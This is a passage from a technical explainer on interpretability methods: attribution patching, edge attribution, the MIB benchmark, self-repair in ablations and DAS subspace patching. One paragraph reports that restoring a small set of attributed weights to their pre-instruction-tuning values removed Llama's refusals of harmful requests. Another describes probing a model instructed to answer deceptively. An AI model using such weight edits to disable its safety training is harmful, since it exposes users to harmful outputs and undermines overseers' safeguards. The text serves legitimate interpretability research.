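| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **10** | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | **4** | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | **2** |

Each score ranks a different component first. Gradient size measures how strongly the metric responds to a tiny change in the activation, but not how far an intervention would move that activation. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting the component to zero, as Zhang and colleagues show by putting a change of −a into the Taylor expansion. Gradient times activation difference estimates the effect of patching. Component 2 matters for the output, but patching it would change nothing because its activation is the same in both runs.

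A study may therefore find that "gradients" fail to predict an intervention's effect when the score it used was not an estimate of that effect. Sensitivity can still help answer other questions. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) used the sensitivity of a forecasting model's output to past inputs to recover which variables drive which in time-series data. This identifies causes in the data, not locations in the model.

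### Saturation and integrated gradients

Even the right score can fail when the metric is strongly nonlinear. For example, if a network outputs min(a + b, 1) and a = b = 1, the sum is 2, so a small change in either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. Removing either input alone also has no effect, because the other keeps the output at 1, but removing both reduces the output to 0. The gradients correctly predict each single ablation, but neither gradients nor single ablations reveal the joint effect.

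If instead a = 2 and b = 0, the gradients are still zero, but removing a alone now lowers the output by 1, so the gradient does not predict even the single ablation's effect.

Integrated gradients address the problem by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input instead of measuring it only at the end. If x is the input and x̄ the baseline, the score of entry i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

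For a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the path raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The output rises with slope 1 in each input until both reach 0.5, then stays flat. The average slope is 0.5, so each input receives a score of 0.5. For a = 2 and b = 0, the same calculation gives a score of 1 for a and 0 for b.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the first example, they therefore split the joint effect of 1 equally between the two inputs. A score of 0.5 is wrong as a prediction of the effect of removing a alone, which is zero, but it is a useful sign that a belongs to a group that matters. The scores also depend on the baseline. If a and b started at 0.6 each, their sum would be above the ceiling along the entire path and both scores would be zero.

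### The corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large true effects that attribution patching ranked low. In Pythia-12B, many of these false negatives were attention queries and keys. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query barely alters the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Swapping in the query from another prompt may still move the attention to a different token.

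Their first correction recomputes this step exactly. For each query or key, they compute the attention weights the patch would produce, subtract the clean weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient with respect to the attention weights. They then approximate only the rest of the model linearly. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

The second kind of false negative occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as can happen when later components compensate for a change (self-repair, which the next section covers). Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 5 and its indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

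Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by recomputing the scores with the gradient blocked through a different layer each time and averaging the absolute values. This requires one backward pass per layer. They call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*.

Researchers recommend using the scores to decide what to patch first. They rank components by score and then patch the highest-ranked ones, which exposes any that scored too high. Components that scored too low are harder to catch, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components and use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the effect any single one could still have.

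In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with much less compute than the alternatives tested, such as patching components in groups, and AtP\* improved on it. The method did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts. Averaging over many prompt pairs also reduced the need for the second correction, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another. The study compared rankings but did not test whether the scores predict the size of an effect.

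Kramár and colleagues expect the approximation to work best for small components, such as neurons and attention heads, and are less sure about whole layers. Patching a larger component usually changes more of the computation, so the curvature matters more. One source of curvature is the normalisation step before each block, which rescales the whole stream. The clean and corrupted streams may be about equally long but point in quite different directions, which makes a linear estimate inaccurate unless the researcher holds the scaling factor fixed. Poor estimates for whole layers matter less because a model has few layers, and researchers can usually patch them all.

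### Scoring connections between components

Attribution patching also works for the connections, or edges, between components. As in path patching, we corrupt only what component u sends to component v. Since the residual stream is a sum, this changes v's input by u′ − u. The estimated effect of the edge is therefore

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∂M/∂(input of v).

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* as a faster alternative to ACDC, which patches connections (edges) one after another and discards those with little effect. EAP scores all the edges together, using two forward passes and one backward pass. They were surprised that EAP also identified known circuits better than ACDC, since it only approximates ACDC's patching. Using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest could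 improve the results.

EAP also has the saturation problem, so a later version, EAP-IG, adapts integrated gradients. It moves the input embeddings from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in several steps, often five, computes the gradient at each step, and uses the average in place of the single gradient in the EAP formula. Another version interpolates the activations of each layer in turn, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

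The difference can determine whether a circuit is faithful. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) measures faithfulness as the share of the behaviour metric that a circuit reproduces when the rest of the model receives corrupted activations. On a subject-verb agreement task, the EAP circuit with about 250 edges shared more edges with the circuit from real patching than the EAP-IG circuit did. But the EAP circuit was quite unfaithful, while the other two were quite faithful. EAP probably did worse because it missed one crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

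The same paper gives a more extreme case from the John-and-Mary task, where the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-built circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%. For a task about completing a range of years with a later year, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%. An attribution method can therefore find almost all of a known circuit and still miss a part that the rest depends on to work.

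### What the benchmark measures

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are John-and-Mary prompts, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Each method ranks the model's edges or components. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes from the top of the ranking, ranging from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and gives everything outside the circuit its activation from a counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

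f(C) = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(N) − M(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference.

The benchmark summarises the ten results with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. Methods score well on it by finding components that help the model answer correctly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. CMD increases whether a circuit does better or worse than the model, so a method also has to find the components that work against the right answer. The table gives some of the CMD scores.

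| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too costly |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

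EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average. On arithmetic in Llama, both forms of EAP-IG scored 0.00 and plain EAP scored 0.01, all close to the best possible score. Every method did worse on the harder science questions, where plain EAP beat both forms of EAP-IG. Methods that ranked whole components instead of edges did worse throughout, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing edges.

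Real patching scored highest on only one of the three tasks where it was practical for Mueller and colleagues to run it. They also trained a small model to contain a circuit they had chosen in advance, and measured how often each method ranked an edge in that circuit above one outside it. This score, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Real patching scored only 0.28, compared with 0.73 for plain EAP and 0.71 and 0.81 for the two forms of EAP-IG.

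The approximations can't predict the effect of a patch better than patching itself. One possible reason for the result is that Mueller and colleagues ran patching on fewer examples because it is so slow. They also point out that patching measures each edge with all the others intact, whereas the benchmark corrupts many edges at once. Attribution methods also score edges separately, but integrated gradients take the slope at points where the rest of the model is already partly corrupted. MIB scores therefore measure which rankings produce good circuits, not how accurately each score predicts the effect of its own intervention.

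Later work has improved on the original methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that RelP, which changes how gradients pass back through the model's nonlinear steps, works well both for edges between large components and for fine-grained features.

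MIB's second track tests how well methods find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. Methods trained to find a suitable subspace for the variable did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual entries of the activation vector.

### Learning the scores by intervention

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the method at the top of the MIB leaderboard in 2026. The method learns a score s for each component from interventions on many components at once. The scores start at zero, and the model itself does not change. Each training step has four parts.

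1. Draw a random number k, the number of components that may stay intact.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, using α = σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c is a constant chosen to give the right total.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by α times its normal value plus (1 − α) times its value on a counterfactual prompt.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

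Varying k produces a single ranking that has to work for circuits of every size, each nested inside the next like a Russian doll.

The method is closely related to the simpler scores. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient in its first step equals the gradient-times-activation-difference score, computed while the model is partly corrupted. After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's scores are on average a form of integrated gradients. Further training lets the method adjust each score based on the others.

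On the leaderboard's hidden test data, the method had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the method's circuits moved the logit difference 5.6 times as far as the full model does. They do this by keeping components that favour the right answer and leaving out those that oppose it, so they score well on CPR but do not reproduce the model's normal behaviour.

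Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others. Large circuits also dominate the area under the curve, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They propose a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and counts how often the circuit makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one. On that measure, their standard method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and came a close second for others.

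They also compared how the methods rank whole components. The weaker gradient methods ranked MLP blocks differently from Matryoshka attribution but ranked attention heads in nearly the same way, while real patching gave rankings similar to Matryoshka's. This fits Kramár and colleagues' advice to be more careful with linear estimates for large components.

In another experiment, the researchers used Matryoshka attribution to score the weight changes between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, to find which ones make the model refuse harmful requests. Restoring the 1% of weights with the highest scores to their values before instruction tuning raised a measure of harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, while the model's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When the researchers chose the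 1% with a variant of integrated gradients instead, compliance rose to 59.5 and the instruction-following score fell to 47.5. Matryoshka attribution therefore identified an effective and selective edit, but by Wang and Veitch's argument in the previous section, this alone doesn't establish that the model computes refusal in those weights.

### When attribution methods agree with each other

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between attribution methods on which features to select predicts the results of interventions. They used features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 7 of GPT-2 small and a set of positive and negative film reviews.

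SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory. It adds the inputs to a calculation in different orders and scores each input by the average change in the output when it is added. In the min(a + b, 1) example, whichever input is added first raises the output by 1 and the second doesn't change it, so each scores 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the sentiment of a review from 116 features, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times the difference from an average activation. The three rankings had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the size of this change only weakly, with correlations of 0.28 each. The gradient-times-difference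 score had a correlation of 0.20, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. No method predicted whether a feature would push towards "wonderful" or "awful".

Averaging over reviews explains part of this last failure. Scores for an individual review predicted the direction better than averaged scores did, but among active features the correlations were still only 0.09 to 0.14.

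Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that deleting a word makes small changes to many features.

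These results give a reason not to treat agreement as validation, but they don't directly test attribution patching. The scores explained the small network that predicts sentiment, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice between two words. A feature can matter to the sentiment network and be irrelevant to GPT-2's choice even if the attribution method works perfectly. Attribution patching avoids this mismatch because it takes its gradients through the language model itself.

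### Sensitive features and a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively. They studied a probe at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder at that layer once by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's, and once by the average size of the gradient of logit("True") − logit("False") with respect to the feature.

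The rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the proportion stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. The expected overlap by chance is less than one feature in the top 100, so the overlap is real but small.

The researchers then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered either "True" or "False" every time. In a longer sweep, the rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because some of the additional features pushed the answer the other way.

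A comparison of sets of 16 features shows how the gradient ranking did by itself.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by probe alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| High on both the probe and gradient lists | 12.1% |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Ablating the features with the largest gradients had no more effect than ablating those most aligned with the probe, which is evidence against choosing features by gradient size alone. However, features near the top of both rankings had about twice the effect of the top features from either one, so the gradient added information that the probe's direction lacked.

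We would also expect the weak result for gradients from the earlier table of three components. Removing a barely active feature changes very little, however steep the gradient, and the gradient ranking ignored activation. The procedure that chose the most effective set in the study did take activation into account, but it aimed to reconstruct the probe's output and used no gradients from the model's answer. None of the five sets was chosen using gradient times activation, which estimates the effect of removal, so the study doesn't show that attribution patching would have failed here. It also covers only one model, layer and autoencoder.

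The changed answers also don't mean that the model became more honest. In one test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features influence the choice between the two words, but this doesn't show that they implement deception.

### Sorting, reversal and redundant components

The clearest reported conflict between gradients and ablation comes from *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained small models from scratch, some to sort a list of numbers and others to reverse one. Each model had four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. The models trained on lists of 3 to 7 numbers, and Ye tested them on lists of 8 to 11 to see which components mattered for generalising to longer lists.

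Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to some of their *weights*, and separately by how much replacing their output with its average reduced accuracy. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting, where the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero instead gave similar means, 0.73 and 0.34.

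The errors on sorting varied by layer. Ye called a component overrated if the gradient ranked it at least six places higher than ablation did, and underrated if the reverse was true. Across ten models, 21 of the 40 heads in the second layer were overrated, while in the last layer 17 of the 40 were underrated and none were overrated. Gradients were on average 3.3 times as large in the second layer as in the last, so a head's gradient rank depended largely on its layer.

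This does not show how well attribution patching would do. The size of a weight gradient reflects how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weights. It doesn't include the component's activation or the difference between two prompts. Ye chose gradient size because people use similar measures to decide which parts of a network to prune. We don't yet know whether the layer pattern appears in pretrained language models.

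Ablation was not a reliable measure on this task either. Removing one overrated component from a sorting model lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing all of a model's overrated components together lowered it by an average of 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results. That somewhat overstates the interaction, because the 3.1 points are for a single component, and removing two would lower accuracy by 6.2 points even if their effects simply added up. The gap varied widely between models. In one, the individual ablations lowered accuracy by an average of 9 points and the joint ablation lowered it by 14. In another, the individual ablations did not lower accuracy on average, but the joint ablation lowered it by 73 points.

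Ye's proposed explanation is that the overrated components can stand in for one another, so removing any one of them does little damage. In a separate test on sorting, removing the two most overrated components reduced accuracy by an average of 25.4 points, though the drop varied widely between models. Removing the two most underrated components reduced it by an average of 13.9 points. The models did need the group of components that the gradient had ranked highly, even though ablating them one at a time made them look dispensable.

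## When do interventions themselves mislead?

Important components of pretrained language models can go undetected, much as they did in Ye's sorting models, because later parts of the model often make up for what an ablation removes. Interventions can also mislead by putting the model into a state that no input would produce. The output may then change as predicted, but through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

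### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2 small's three name mover heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference on John-and-Mary prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads partly compensated as their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

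McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar response in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the direct effect by multiplying the layer's output by the model's final matrix, which gives the layer's own contribution to the logit of the top answer. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because replacing the output also deprives later layers of information, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

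The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. When researchers ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The Chinchilla model showed the effect even though its developers trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Some researchers had earlier suggested that models learn this redundancy from dropout.

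### Where the compensation comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens it exceeded the direct effect that ablation had removed.

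Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes normalisation amplify the rest by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. As a rough indication, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

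Another part comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. That is the correct total effect, but it understates what the head adds. A few neurons often account for much of this response, but they differ between prompts. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

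It is less clear whether compensating components switch on after damage or respond to the ablated component all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, investigated this by changing neurons gradually instead of deleting them. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers moved these neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They then modelled the contribution E of each later component as a straight line:

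E(λ) = b + γλ.

Straight lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the components' contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. A component that switched on only after damage would instead show a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component's support for the right answer grew as the main neurons' support shrank. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights, and argue that self-repair releases opposition already present in the undamaged model.

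This is good evidence for a gradual response, but a negative slope doesn't prove that a component opposes the right answer. The slope is also negative if a component mildly supports the right answer in the clean run and supports it more strongly after an ablation. GPT-2's backup heads fit that description as a group, since their direct contribution was positive before the ablation. The study also covers mainly one task and selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

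Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also removes some of the correction. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

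### Less compensation in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how compensation changes with size in six Pythia models, using John-and-Mary prompts. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and added up the direct contributions those heads had made, D. The fall in the logit difference, H, is then

H = D − R − B − N.

Here R is the change in the heads that suppress the retrieved name, B is the change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation.

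When the researchers removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia-410M, the logit difference rose by about 0.05. In Pythia-12B, removing the same amount lowered it by about 0.38. One reason is that the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so ablation can remove less suppression in the larger model. The researchers found a similar trend in the OPT family of models.

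They then repeated a larger ablation while holding the responding heads at their clean outputs. All values in the table are in logits, and a negative fall means the logit difference rose.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
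| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, a reader relying on an ordinary ablation would conclude that the retrieval heads don't matter at all. In the three largest, the ablation captures more than half of their direct contribution. Individual backup heads still compensate for the ablated heads in the 12B model, though. Holding the backups fixed increased the damage by 0.30 logits, even though the net direct contribution of the remaining heads had risen by only 0.07. The net rise may have been so small because other heads' contributions fell, offsetting the backups' increase.

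McGrath and colleagues found 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, which doesn't contradict this trend because they ablated whole attention layers and tested factual recall. But Gupta and colleagues studied only one task, and their largest model is small by current standards, so we don't know whether the trend continues.

### Finding the backups

Comparing direct and total effects takes little compute and can reveal compensation. But a head that supplies information to other heads can have almost no direct effect even if it is important, and the comparison doesn't identify which components compensate.

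Joint ablation can identify them, just as removing one input of an OR gate has an effect once the other is gone. Gong and colleagues turn this into a score for each candidate component u, given a set S of components already known to matter:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is gone − effect of removing u when S is present.

There is a proof that, in the intact model, measuring a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone may not be enough to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

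The researchers' score identified the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small with an AUROC of 0.941. The best score they calculated from the intact model, a version of AtP\*, reached 0.665. Their score also depended on which heads they removed first. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the three name movers, the AUROC averaged 0.40. With the name movers removed, holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their clean outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

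The method must start from a known set of important components, and it worked less well elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four kinds of heads, the scores agreed with measured compensation in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

Single ablations are still useful despite compensation. Compensation is usually incomplete, and a few components tend to matter much more than the rest, so Rushing and Nanda expect ablation to find most of the important ones. Errors are more likely for borderline components, or on narrow sets of prompts where compensation is complete.

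### Choosing the replacement value

An ablation also requires choosing what replaces the component's output. Researchers can use zero, the component's average output (mean ablation), its output on another prompt (resample ablation), or the constant that gives the model the lowest average loss (optimal ablation).

Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how different these interventions can be. If a neuron has the value a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing its value with v puts it at

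λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

Suppose the neuron averages 9 over the dataset. In one pair of prompts, its value is 10 for the true statement and 8 for the false one. In another pair, the values are 9.6 and 9.4. We ablate the neuron on the true statements.

| Replacement | λ for the pair 10 and 8 | λ for the pair 9.6 and 9.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −9 | −95 |
| Dataset mean, 9 | 0 | −5 |
| Value from an unrelated prompt, 12 | 3 | 25 |
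| Value from the partner prompt | −1 | −1 |

In the first pair, mean ablation removes the difference between true and false, as intended. Zero ablation pushes the neuron far past its value for the opposite statement, and the unrelated prompt strengthens the signal we wanted to remove. The numbers for the second pair are larger because the neuron's values for the two statements are almost the same, so even a small change is many times the difference between those values.

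Zero ablation can also strongly affect normalisation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Normalisation amplified the remaining logits on every token after zero ablation, on 99% of tokens after mean ablation and on 91% after resampling. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been contributing to it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding normalisation fixed.

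The alternatives have weaknesses too. Mean ablation can give a component a value it never takes, for example when its output is always near 0 or near 10. Resampling uses values the component produces on other prompts, but these may not fit the current one. McGrath and colleagues also found that results varied a lot between replacement prompts, and used 15 for each ablation. Optimal ablation, by definition, raises the average loss no more than zero or mean ablation does, so a badly chosen constant is less likely to make a component look important. But it still uses the same value for every prompt, and later components can still compensate.

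A matched prompt that differs only in the variable being studied gives the most controlled replacement. Even then, as Li and colleagues point out, patching a component may change the response even though other components would preserve the behaviour if that component were ablated.

### Patching a direction that the model doesn't use

Patching a whole component replaces everything it represents. To change a single variable, researchers can patch along one direction v of length 1, replacing only that part of the activation h with the corresponding part of another prompt's activation h′:

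h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions or multidimensional subspaces to patch. The researcher first writes an algorithm that the model might be using and chooses one of its variables, such as the order of the two names. The algorithm predicts how the answer should change if that variable took its value from another prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace until patching it changes the model's answer as predicted. The share of answers that match the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

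*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a search for a direction to patch can succeed without finding anything the model uses. For a patch to work, the direction must have different values on the two prompts, and changing it must be able to affect the output. The sum of two unrelated directions can have both properties. One, called *disconnected*, varies between prompts but has no effect downstream. The other, called *dormant*, could affect the output but has almost the same value on every prompt.

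They illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x. The first hidden unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch from a run on x = 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the first unit has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching the second has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. But if we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two units, the formula adds (2, 2, 0) to the original values. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but no input could produce the hidden values (3, 2, 1).

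MLPs have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's second matrix converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output.

The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that supply the repeated name's position and the name movers that use it, but earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in it for the order of the names, and patched along that direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders. They then repeated the patch after removing the disconnected part of the direction, which should make little difference if the direction carries the information.

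| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, but the residual stream direction did not. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream direction a genuine representation of name order, and other experiments on the mechanism supported this.

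They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit like those made by ROME. An edit might therefore work by activating a dormant direction in a layer that never stored the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them.

### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They point out that natural variation between inputs usually includes some variation that later weights do not pass on. A direction the model uses can therefore also have a disconnected part, and the test may wrongly reject it.

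Their example is the third unit of the toy network. After they remove its disconnected part, patching along the remaining direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. However, that direction is now shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions in this network.

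Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer lets the illusory direction take the role of the third unit. They argue that the distinction is more meaningful in a transformer, where a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as MLP neurons and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure for one component among several, since a component that reliably removes almost half of the logit difference matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

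Both sides accept the geometry but disagree about what a successful patch of this kind shows. Wu and colleagues think a well-supported case would reveal latent causal structure in the network, while Makelov and colleagues think the patch creates a route that the model wasn't using. In the layer 8 example, the result of patching the whole MLP favours the second interpretation, because that patch used only values that the MLP takes on real prompts and it slightly strengthened the original answer.

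The MLP may still contain two representations of name order whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. We also can't tell from this example how many published DAS results have the same problem.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

DAS uses linear maps, so it can find only variables that lie in flat subspaces of the activations. A model might encode some variables non-linearly, but allowing non-linear maps creates another problem.

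Suppose a network has memorised the last digit of a + b for all 100 pairs of digits, and each pair produces a different activation in some layer. We want to test the false claim that the network separately computes whether the answer is odd and what half the answer is, rounded down, and then combines them as

answer = 2 × half + odd.

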